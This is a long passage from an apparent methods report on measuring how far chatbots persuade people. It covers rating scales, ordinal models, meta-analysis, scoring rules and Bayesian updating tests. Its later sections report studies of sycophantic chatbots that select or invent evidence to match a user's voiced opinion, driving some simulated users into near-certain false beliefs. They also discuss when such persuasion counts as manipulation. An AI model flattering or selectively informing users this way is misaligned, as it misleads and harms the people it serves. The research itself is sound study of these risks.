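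The choice of measure can change which of two chatbots looks more persuasive. A chatbot that moves people from 50 to 60 raises agreement by two points more than one that moves people from 85 to 93, but its effect is smaller on either of the other measures. One chatbot's average will stay higher however researchers stretch parts of the scale only if it leaves a larger share of people above every point on it. An effect of nine points is therefore safer evidence that people moved towards the persuader than of how far they moved.

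The ends of the scale also limit how far a rating can move. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points, however good the argument is. This is a ceiling effect, and the equivalent at the bottom of the scale is a floor effect. To limit both effects, *Levers* used issues with moderate public support in its first round of conversations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, so their ratings had room to move in either direction.

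Starting points still make a large difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose first rating was at the 25th percentile (three quarters of participants began higher) and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. This could be a ceiling effect, because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale, which limits how much more a better persuader can move them. They may also have already heard the best arguments. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among people who knew less). This gives the second explanation some support, although people who know more may also start with more extreme ratings.

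The transition function T in a formal model can describe people at 80 responding less than people at 40, but the same data fit two different functions. Arguments may have less effect on supporters, or they may affect supporters just as much but the slider has no room to record it. A chatbot that planned several messages ahead would act differently depending on which was true, since in the second case it would have reason to keep trying to persuade someone who already answers 95.

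Differences in initial agreement also make experiments harder to compare. Unpopular proposals leave more room for agreement to rise than popular ones, so the same chatbot can score higher in a test that uses them. Even among the ten proposals that Hackenburg and colleagues used, the AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points.

### Five steps and the ordinal model

Many studies offer five answers instead of a slider, usually running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". People can answer more consistently on this scale because they don't have to decide between 62 and 67, but it can miss a good deal of movement. If the five answers covered equal bands of the slider, with the middle one covering 40 to 59, the woman who moved from 40 to 55 would choose the middle answer both times. Someone who moved only from 38 to 41 would go up a whole step.

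Averaging several questions helps detect small changes of mind, because a small change is more likely to alter at least one answer. With three five-step items, as in the basic-income study, a person's average can take 13 different values. But the average still assumes that moving from "disagree" to "neutral" counts the same as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Strictly, the five answers are ordinal, which means that they have an order but no defined distances between them.

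Salvi and colleagues used a five-point agreement scale in their 2025 study of the persuasiveness of GPT-4 in conversation, and analysed the answers with an ordinal model. In the usual kind of ordinal model, each person has an underlying level of agreement, which can take any value, and four thresholds divide the possible levels into the five answers. Someone whose level lies between the second and third thresholds chooses the middle answer. The thresholds can be any distance apart, and the model estimates where they lie from how often people choose each answer.

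In its simplest form, the model can be written as

log [P(answer above step k) / P(answer at or below step k)] = β × treated + γ × before − c_k.

Here c_k is the threshold above step k, γ adjusts for the first answer, and β is the effect of the conversation. The ratio in square brackets is the odds of giving an answer higher than k. The conversation multiplies these odds by e^β at every threshold, which is why statisticians call this the proportional-odds model.

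Suppose, for example, that a conversation doubles the odds of answering above any given step among people with the same first answer. If half of them would otherwise have answered above the middle step, their odds go from 1 to 2, and two thirds now do. If a fifth would otherwise have chosen "strongly agree", their odds go from 0.25 to 0.5, and a third now choose it. These increases of 17 and 13 percentage points come from the same change on the hidden line. A looser version of the model lets the effect differ between thresholds, which is useful if a chatbot can make opponents neutral but cannot make supporters enthusiastic.

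The ordinal model solves the problem of unequal steps without assuming how unequal they are, but it usually uses the same thresholds for everyone. If one person says "strongly agree" about any policy she would vote for and another saves it for causes he would march for, their different uses of the words will show up in the results as different levels of support. Estimating separate thresholds would take many answers from each person, and most of these experiments ask about one issue, once before the conversation and once after.

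The hidden line also has no natural unit. Its unit depends on an assumed amount of random variation in people's levels, so β measures the effect of a conversation relative to that variation. An ordinal model can therefore rank the effects of two chatbots on the same question, but equal values of β for a basic income and the monarchy don't show that views on the two topics changed equally.

### Standard deviations

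Researchers who want to compare a 101-point slider with a five-step scale often divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The result no longer depends on the number of steps, but it does depend on who took part. If a population is deeply divided over a basic income and its ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the nine-point effect in the earlier example comes to 0.3 standard deviations. In a population that mostly agrees, with a standard deviation of 18 points, the effect comes to 0.5, even though people moved by the same nine points.

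Dividing every shift by the same standard deviation doesn't fix the scale's problems. A move from 50 to 60 still counts the same as a move from 85 to 95, and a person who starts at 95 can still gain only five points.

Velez and colleagues report that their openly persuasive conversation shifted a combined attitude measure by 0.36 standard deviations and answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by 21 percentage points. No general formula converts one figure into the other. If attitudes followed a bell curve and everyone moved by 0.36 standard deviations, at most about 14 people in every 100 would cross any given dividing line. The 21-point shift suggests that attitudes did not follow a bell curve, that some people moved much further than others, or that the yes-or-no question was easier to shift than the combined measure. The effect can seem much larger or smaller depending on which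 figure a reader sees.

### What an average can hide

An average persuasive effect of nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine points, or that 15 people in every 100 moved by 60 points and the rest did not move at all. In the second case, the chatbot has turned a small group of opponents into supporters. A developer worried about manipulation would want to know who those people were and what the chatbot told them.

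In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. Average belief moved substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage. But the conversations that argued against it produced more large changes of mind. Averages can miss this difference, so two chatbots with equal averages could pose quite different risks, depending on whether the belief change is concentrated in a few people.

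Counts of large individual shifts include some noise. A participant who answers 30 by mistake before the conversation and corrects it to 80 afterward appears to have changed their mind. Control groups contain such people too, so researchers can compare the proportion of large shifts in each group.

They can also compare how many people finish beyond a given point on the scale. Suppose that 10% of the control group and 25% of the treated group finish above 70. At least 15% of the treated group must then be above 70 because of the conversation. The figure could be higher if the conversation also kept some people from finishing above 70 who otherwise would have. This kind of experiment can't show how many, since each person either had the conversation or did not.

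An average effect is also only one summary of the distribution of later states that the transition function T describes. To estimate more of that distribution, researchers would need to report the full spread of later answers for people who started at each point on the scale, in both the treatment and control groups. The largest experiments have enough participants to do this, at least for broad bands of the scale, but the results would still describe only positions on a slider.

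### Seven studies of "persuasion"

The lack of a common scale becomes more serious when researchers combine studies. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants to find out whether AI persuades people better than other people do. The studies supplied 12 separate estimates:

- Four measured attitude change on political issues, in five steps.
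- Three measured support for a policy. One used five steps and the other two used a scale from 0 to 100.
- One measured agreement with propaganda claims, in five steps.
- One measured what people intended to do about a health issue, also in five steps.
- Two asked people to rate how effective a pro-vaccination message was.
- One recorded whether people taking a quiz complied with the persuader.

A person can rate a vaccination message as highly effective because she was already vaccinated and thinks it would work on her neighbour. A person in the quiz can go along with a persuader on a question he has never thought about and doesn't care about. Neither has necessarily changed an attitude, as the woman did when she went from 40 to 55. Hölbling and colleagues say that ratings of a message may overstate its real influence, so where a study offered a choice, they preferred measures of intention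 or compliance.

The meta-analysis converted every result into Hedges' g, which is the difference between the AI group's average and the human group's average, divided by the standard deviation and slightly adjusted for small samples. The pooled result was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so AI and human persuaders did about equally well. Because the comparison was with human persuaders and not with a control group, this result doesn't show how much either of them changed people's views. If both had moved people by 20 points, or if neither had moved anyone, g would be zero.

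The result is also out of date as a comparison of AI with people. Seven of the 12 estimates come from single messages rather than conversations, and several of those used GPT-3, a model from 2020. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a much newer AI that could answer objections, and it beat every group of humans when the length and speed of its writing were not restricted.

Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between the 12 estimates. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the choice of model, the subject, and whether the AI could hold a conversation. None had a significant effect on its own. Together they appeared to explain 82% of the variation, but that analysis fitted six coefficients to 12 estimates, and the researchers warn that the result may reflect noise. They did not test whether the choice of outcome made a difference, and with so few studies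 they could hardly have separated its effect from those of other differences between the studies. For instance, all the estimates of compliance and intention come from a single quiz and a single health study.

Pooling studies can still answer a loose question, such as whether AI tends to do better or worse than people at whatever each study called persuasion. It can estimate how a conversation changes a person's state only if a one-step increase in support for a policy and choosing the quiz answer a persuader wants are amounts of the same thing. For now, the closest estimates come from experiments that ask everyone the same question in the same format and report results separately for people with different initial answers.

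## Probability judgements and the comparison with Bayesian updating

Researchers can solve part of the scale problem by asking people how likely a claim is to be true instead of how much they agree with it. A credence of 0.7 means the same odds, 7 to 3, for everyone who holds it. If someone gives 70% to each of a hundred claims, about 70 should turn out to be true, and researchers can count how many do. People are calibrated if their answers pass this check at every level of probability.

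Agreement ratings don't allow such a count. If a government introduces a basic income and employment doesn't fall, the woman's later credence of 0.5 that it would fall was closer to the truth than her earlier 0.7. But no such outcome could show that her agreement rating of 55 was more accurate than her rating of 40.

When people report their beliefs as probabilities, there is also a reason to measure change in odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of the new evidence, so going from 0.85 to 0.95 takes much stronger evidence than going from 0.5 to 0.6.

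Many statements in persuasion experiments, including the policy proposals, are value judgements and have no probability to elicit. Some philosophers do assign probabilities to moral claims, but those probabilities can't be scored against any outcome. Researchers can instead ask about the factual claims behind a policy, such as its cost, though people can agree on all of those and still disagree about the policy. A forecast of how a basic income would affect employment does have a probability, but nobody can score it unless a government introduces the policy. Trivia questions and conspiracy theories are easier to score because they concern things that either happened or didn't.

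### Rewards for honest answers

Researchers often pay people for accurate probabilities using a scoring rule, a formula that calculates a penalty from the stated probability and the eventual outcome. Under the quadratic rule, or Brier score, the penalty is (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

| Stated probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Average penalty at a credence of 0.7 |
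|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Honesty gives the lowest average penalty. The same goes for any credence p, because

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on her answer, and the second is zero only when q = p. The squaring is essential, because if the penalty were the distance between q and x, an honest answer of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a false claim of certainty only 0.30.

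People who dislike risk may still shade their answers towards 0.5 to avoid a large loss. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) removes this motive in theory by offering a fixed prize and letting the score determine the chance of winning it. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then answer honestly, however they feel about risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report a probability truthfully when doing so gives them the best chance of a prize. They told students the probability that a random draw had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report it. A student who answered q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the true probability was 0.8, answering truthfully gave a 96% chance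 of winning with a red urn and 36% with a blue one, or 84% overall. Answering 0.7 raised the lower of these chances from 36% to 51% and reduced the other to 91%, which lowered the overall chance by one percentage point, to 83%.

The students only had to repeat a number that was in front of them, but 41.5% of answers were wrong in the group that saw how each answer affected their chances of winning. In a group told only that honesty gave the best chance of winning, 21.7% were wrong. When the true figure was not 0.5, 28.3% of answers in the first group erred towards 0.5, compared with 5.8% in the second. Students who discovered the incentives gradually, through feedback after each round, started at the lower error rate but rose to 34.2% by the last two rounds.

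Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon later compared several incentive methods with plain unpaid questions online. Their results suggest that the theoretical advantages of the incentives do not always produce better data, according to the blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

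In a persuasion experiment, this kind of shading would make belief shifts look smaller. Suppose a chatbot moves someone's probability for a claim from 0.6 to 0.9, and she shades both answers a third of the way towards 0.5. She reports 0.57 and 0.77, a shift of 20 percentage points instead of 30. The Pittsburgh results support telling people that honest answers are in their interest, without showing them the formula.

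### Chatbot experiments with known answers

When a question has a right answer, researchers can find out whether a chatbot left people better or worse informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took it alone, and others while chatting with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

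People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions (78.0% and 62.4%). Averaged over both kinds of question, people who talked to Claude got about 69% right, roughly the same as people who took the quiz alone.

The quiz takers also rated their confidence, but these results are based only on their answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people for probabilities before and after they chatted with a model about difficult two-choice questions. The probability people gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, and that answer was right 75% of the time.

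### Bayes' rule and the strength of an argument

Known answers show whether people ended up closer to the truth, but not whether they reasoned well from what they heard. Bayes' rule offers a standard for that:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The woman's credence of 0.7 that employment would fall corresponds to odds of 2.33. If she learns of a trial result with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, her odds should halve to 1.17, a credence of 0.54.

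Researchers can check a step like this when the evidence is simple. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) does this for people's beliefs about how often an AI system is right. It infers how firmly a person holds her starting belief from what she expects to believe after seeing one correct answer and after seeing one incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 60% and expects one correct answer to raise her belief to 64% holds it roughly as firmly as nine earlier observations would justify. One incorrect answer should then lower it from 60% to 54%.

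Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a chatbot's three paragraphs about a basic income, because it depends on how the chatbot selected its points and what else it could have written if the facts had been different. Economists have therefore looked for signs of poor updating that can be detected from a person's credences alone.

### The movement test

A Bayesian's current credence equals the average of her possible next credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects her credence to average 0.8 tomorrow, it should already be 0.8 today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

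*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) builds a test on this property. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and is zero when p is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian whose prior (starting credence) is correct and who understands where the evidence comes from, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction.

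The proof takes one line of algebra. When a credence goes from p to p′, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The Bayesian knows p before the evidence arrives, and the average of p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages to zero. Adding up the steps extends the result to a conversation of any length.

Suppose someone's credence runs 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8. Each change is 0.3, or 0.09 when squared, so movement is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09. Movement is therefore three times the reduction in uncertainty, which is more than her final confidence seems to warrant.

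But the equality holds only on average, so a single path can depart from it. Suppose each piece of evidence she receives points the right way 80% of the time. The first piece can move her belief from 0.5 to 0.8. The second can then have one of two effects.

| Second piece of evidence | Probability | New credence | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the first | 68% | 0.94 | 0.020 | 0.105 |
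| Contradicts the first | 32% | 0.50 | 0.090 | −0.090 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

If the second piece of evidence contradicts the first, she changes her estimate a lot and becomes less certain, as she should. A perfect Bayesian would give the estimates 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, in that order, in 8% of conversations like this one.

One person's series of credences is seldom enough to show bad updating. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes) above 2.69, but reaching that total would take thirty jumps of 0.3. Researchers therefore usually need to pool many people's answers and ask for a credence after every message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) simulates belief change at that level of detail, but most persuasion experiments ask only before and after the conversation.

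With only two answers, the test can miss an obvious failure. The term 2p − 1 is zero when p is 0.5, so movement equals uncertainty reduction for anyone who starts there, wherever they end up. If a chatbot moved every participant from 0.5 to 0.75, the test would detect nothing, even though Bayesians with correct priors could not all expect to move the same way. This is a problem for experiments that recruit undecided people to leave room for movement in both directions.

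Careless answers cause the opposite error. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in each answer adds an average of 0.02 to the excess movement at every step, which is about half of the total expected movement in the table.

The test also cannot be applied to attitudes. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expectations about a quantity can be highly likely for some Bayesian if nobody knows how widely that quantity might vary. Probabilities avoid this problem because p determines how uncertain the person is. A rating of 40 for a basic income is not a probability, so p(1 − p) has no meaning for it.

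People often fail the test without anybody trying to persuade them. In the 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters predicting nearly 300 geopolitical events. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%, and only implausibly large errors in recording the forecasters' beliefs could explain the gap. Overreacting to new evidence or neglecting prior evidence tends to produce too much movement, while underreaction and confirmation bias tend to produce too little. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets.

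### Movement towards a randomly assigned side

Experiments that choose the persuader's side by chance allow a different comparison. Suppose a chatbot argues about many factual claims, and a coin toss determines whether it argues for or against each one. Three premises describe an ideal audience:

1. They update by Bayes' rule.
2. Their priors are calibrated, so that 70% of the claims they consider 70% likely are true.
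3. They know which side the chatbot is on and correctly model how it selects its evidence for that side, including the fact that a coin toss chose the side.

Therefore, averaged over many claims, their credences do not move towards the chatbot's side. The side it argues for is not in itself evidence about whether the claim is true. Once they know the side, they expect a persuasive case, and they judge the evidence by how much better or worse it is than they would expect if the claim were false. A strong case raises their credence, a weak one lowers it, and the two effects cancel out on average.

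For example, suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and two newspaper headlines bear on it. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, independently of the other. The chatbot reads both and passes on one that supports its side if it can. One listener takes this selection into account, while the other assumes that the chatbot picked a headline at random.

| Headline the chatbot passes on | Probability | Credence if the listener allows for selection | Credence if the listener assumes a random pick |
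|---|---|---|---|
| Supports its side | 74% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Contradicts its side | 26% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Both listeners apply Bayes' rule correctly, and every headline is real. The first listener ends up, on average, where she started, but the second moves five points towards whichever side the coin toss gave the chatbot.

Systematic movement towards a random side therefore shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Listeners may reason badly, as when a message about losing $1,500 a month affects them more than a message about gaining the same amount. Or they may reason well from a mistaken idea of how the chatbot works, like the buyer in Acemoglu's model who doesn't realise that the platform recognises glossy products. Errors in their priors matter less. If people start out too sceptical of a claim, good evidence tends to raise their credence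 whichever side the chatbot is on, so most of the error cancels out. It would not cancel out if the chatbot always argued against people's existing views.

Liu and colleagues chose sides at random, and accuracy moved towards Claude's side by an average of about 14 percentage points. The argument doesn't apply directly to these results, because choices can shift even when average credence doesn't. In a well-known example from the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow, 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor designs an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The judge knows this, so her credence in guilt rises to 0.5 after an incriminating result and falls to zero otherwise. Her average credence is still 0.3, but she convicts 60% of defendants, twice as many as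 are guilty.

Even if the quiz takers' credences moved as their answers did, there would be an obvious reason to doubt the third premise. The researchers told them only that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". In everyday life, people who offer an answer are right more often than not, so it would be reasonable to give Claude's answers some weight. The quiz takers seem to have revised that assumption as they went along. Their compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when Claude argued for a wrong answer, but didn't fall significantly when it argued for a right one. An experimenter could rule out part of this explanation by telling participants about the coin toss. Any movement after that warning would be better evidence of faulty reasoning.

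### A Bayesian who talks to a sycophant

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how far mistaken assumptions about a chatbot can mislead someone, even if they update their beliefs perfectly. The paper aims to explain "delusional spiraling", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. For example, an accountant named Eugene Torres started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. A common explanation for this spiraling is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

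In the model, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 0.5. They are in fact safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current credence. At 0.7 she says that vaccines are safe 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply is a random, accurate choice. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
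4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations at eleven proportions of sycophantic replies, ranging from 0 to 1, with 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous.

A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. Twelve more replies against vaccines than for them take her past 99% confidence. Such catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and half of the conversations ended in one when all replies were. A chatbot that made up evidence at random also misled users, but less often, because it did not respond to what they said.

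The feedback is visible after a single reply. Suppose a fully sycophantic chatbot has moved the user from 0.5 to 0.6. She now has a 60% chance of voicing the opinion she favours, which takes her to 0.69, and a 40% chance of voicing the other, which takes her back to 0.5. Her next credence averages 0.615 instead of 0.6. Expected movement is 0.009 and expected uncertainty reduction is 0.012, so a large group of such users would show too little movement relative to uncertainty reduction. Confirmation bias usually produces this pattern, but this user has no such bias.

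Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true evidence but let it choose which piece to report. A random piece points the wrong way 40% of the time, while at least one of two pieces does so 64% of the time. Catastrophic spirals became less common, but their frequency still increased with sycophancy.

They also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot selects its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She first considers every level of sycophancy equally likely, then learns about the chatbot and vaccines at the same time. Her rate of catastrophic spirals was much lower than the naive user's. It was significantly above the rate for an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, and declined from 60% upwards because she could recognise heavy flattery and discount it. A chatbot that reported only true evidence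 was more dangerous to her than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect statistically.

Understanding the chatbot limits the harm considerably. The informed user's credences are calibrated across the range of chatbots she considers possible, so when she is 99% sure, she should be wrong about one time in a hundred. Averaged over that range, at most about 1% of her conversations can include a catastrophic spiral, although the rate can be higher with a particular chatbot. The result that half of the conversations end in delusion depends on the naive user's false assumption.

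A slightly different kind of sycophancy does not change average belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a chatbot that produces typical examples of whatever hypothesis the user proposes, and a user who takes these examples for independent evidence. If a hundred users are split evenly between two hypotheses, about fifty become nearly certain of each. The average credence remains 0.5, and nobody has got closer to the truth. These users would also pass the movement test, because they see the examples exactly as often as their own beliefs predict.

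Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points. When it showed sequences from a fixed random list, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. People could propose a new rule each round, so these changes do not all measure confidence in a single claim. More people also dropped out before the final rating in the random condition, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

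Both models leave out parts of real spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Such praise may influence users by appealing to their vanity or loneliness, as well as by giving them evidence. The simulations show that a spiral can happen without faulty reasoning, but they don't show that the people who have suffered one reasoned well.

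### Whether manipulation requires a departure from Bayes

A person can depart from Bayesian updating without being manipulated. No one was persuading the forecasters who changed their minds too much, and someone can underreact to strong evidence from an honest chatbot. The definition reconstructed from the formal literature also requires the system to gain from the difference between the person's state and the ideal one.

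Manipulation does not require a departure from Bayesian updating either, if a departure means a mistake in applying Bayes' rule. The naive user makes no such mistake, so a definition that required one would not cover a chatbot that tells her only the facts she wants to hear. Guilt can also move the woman from 40 to 55 without changing her credence in any factual claim, so there is no factual update to check against Bayes' rule.

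The answer changes if the ideal reasoner must also understand how the chatbot selects its evidence, as the fully rational buyer in Acemoglu's model understands the platform. The naive user then falls short of the ideal, and she can count as manipulated under the definition if the chatbot gains from her mistake. Researchers applying this standard to a real conversation would need to know how the chatbot selects what it says and what the person believes about that selection, and experiments rarely measure those beliefs.

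Even this stricter standard does not cover the informed user who, by bad luck, becomes 99% sure of something false. She has reasoned correctly from everything she knows, so her belief is by definition the one an ideal reasoner would hold, although a less sycophantic chatbot would have been less likely to lead her to it. Anyone who thinks the chatbot manipulated her needs to compare her with something other than an ideal reasoner, such as the same user after an impartial conversation.

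## Whether an answer reports a belief the person holds

The persuasive effect and the comparison with Bayes' rule both depend on people's answers matching what they believe. But the woman who went from 40 to 55 may have said 55 because the chatbot had made an effort with her and she didn't want to seem stubborn. Truthful report, one of the six requirements, means that a change in a person's answer must come from a change in what they think.

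An answer on the slider can be split into three parts:

answer = b + e + r.

Here b is the belief or attitude the person holds, expressed in points on the slider, and e is random noise. The reporting shift, r, is the push that the situation gives to the answer, for instance through politeness. Averaging over many people removes e but not r, which can push everyone the same way. Writing T for the group that heard the argument and C for the control group,

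persuasive effect = (average b in T − average b in C) + (average r in T − average r in C).

The control group removes the shift in how people report their attitudes only if that shift is equal, on average, in both groups. Suppose ratings rise by 12 points after the persuasive chat and by 2 after a control chat about autumn. If politeness accounts for 4 of the 12 points and 1 of the 2, attitudes changed by 8 points in the persuaded group and 1 in the control group. The true difference is 7 points, but the difference in ratings is 10.

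Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive a similar condition for experiments that show each person two treatments in turn. The first treatment can affect the answer given after the second. This carryover doesn't have to be zero, but combining both rounds gives the right result only if it is equal, on average, whichever treatment comes first. A statistical test is a poor way to check this because it can easily miss a difference large enough to matter. They advise researchers to use what they know about the experiment to argue that the carryover is equal, and to report how large a difference would overturn their conclusion. By that standard, a finding that a chat persuaded people by nine points would be overturned only if the persuasive chat inflated answers by at least nine points more than the control chat did.

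### Answers that please the researcher

Participants who guess a study's purpose may try to help it succeed, which researchers call a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by repeating five published experiments with more than 12,000 people. They told some participants the hypothesis in advance, for example that people prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party. Knowing the hypothesis did not make people's answers fit it any better.

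The researchers then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a site with many experienced survey takers, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference in two samples from another supplier. Even on the researchers' most pessimistic reading of the data, participants giving the answers they thought were wanted would inflate a typical effect only from about 18 to 21 points on a 100-point scale.

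De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, changed what participants thought the researchers wanted in 11 classic tasks. They estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. On a slider where answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is about 4 points. An error that size would be modest in most experiments, but if it affected only the persuaded group, it would make up nearly half of a nine-point effect.

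One objection is that participants can't help a study if they aren't paying attention to it. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes this view to the researcher Sood, whose own work found a lot of noise in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson's data give the objection some support, since many participants could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it.

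Conversations with chatbots hold people's attention better than ordinary surveys, since participants have to type replies for about ten minutes. Participants also see the same question before and after talking to an obvious advocate, which makes the purpose of the study easy to guess. The reassuring results from ordinary surveys may therefore not carry over. Demand could also work the other way, if people who resent being argued with refuse to move the slider. A direct test would tell some participants that the researchers expect the chatbot to succeed and others that they expect it to fail, then compare the persuasive effects. Mummolo and Peterson gave people opposite expectations in two of their experiments, and the results barely changed.

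### Answers that express loyalty

People also use surveys to support their own side. In two experiments reported in *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) gave Americans figures showing small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, got worse or stayed about the same. Participants rated the same figures 5.2 to 9.5 points lower when the question mentioned the opposing party, on a scale where "got better" counted as 100 and "got worse" as 0.

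Since the figures were in the question, ignorance of the facts can't explain the difference. Some people may have answered to show support for their party, while others may sincerely have thought that a small fall achieved by the other party was not much of an improvement. Payment can help to separate these explanations when a question has a right answer. Mummolo and Peterson cite a 2015 study by Bullock and colleagues in which bonuses of a few cents halved the gap between the parties' supporters on factual questions. But some of the people who changed their answers may have chosen the one they expected the researchers to mark as correct, without believing it.

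Constant party loyalty barely distorts a measure of belief change, because it affects the answers before and after the conversation equally. Loyalty can distort the measure more when the conversation brings up a party. If the chatbot mentions that politicians the woman admires support a basic income, her answer of 55 may express support for them rather than a belief about the policy. The control group wasn't told this, so its answers can't be used to correct hers.

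An expressive answer can still be evidence of influence. If the chatbot's operator wants a respondent to sign a petition, her readiness to side with her party may be what the chatbot needed to change. But recording that change as a new belief about the policy's merits would be a mistake.

### The effect of having answered before

The woman who said 40 may be reluctant to say 55 fifteen minutes later, even if that is now her view. For this reason, many researchers used to avoid asking the same question twice. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without a question beforehand in six studies and found that asking beforehand tended to give the same results with much greater precision. Many researchers have since cited the paper to justify asking twice.

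A much larger replication did find a bias. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) put 13,163 American adults through six short experiments each. In two of the six, chosen at random for each participant, they asked the question only once. Asking twice reduced the measured effects by an average of 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). The reduction was 21% in the three experiments that, like chatbot studies, gave different information to different groups. If the same were true of conversations, a measured effect of nine points would have been about 11 without the earlier question.

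If the cause is a wish to be consistent, the control group can't correct this error, because its members have heard no argument and so have little change of mind to hold back. Putting more questions between the two ratings didn't help either. The reduction was, if anything, slightly greater.

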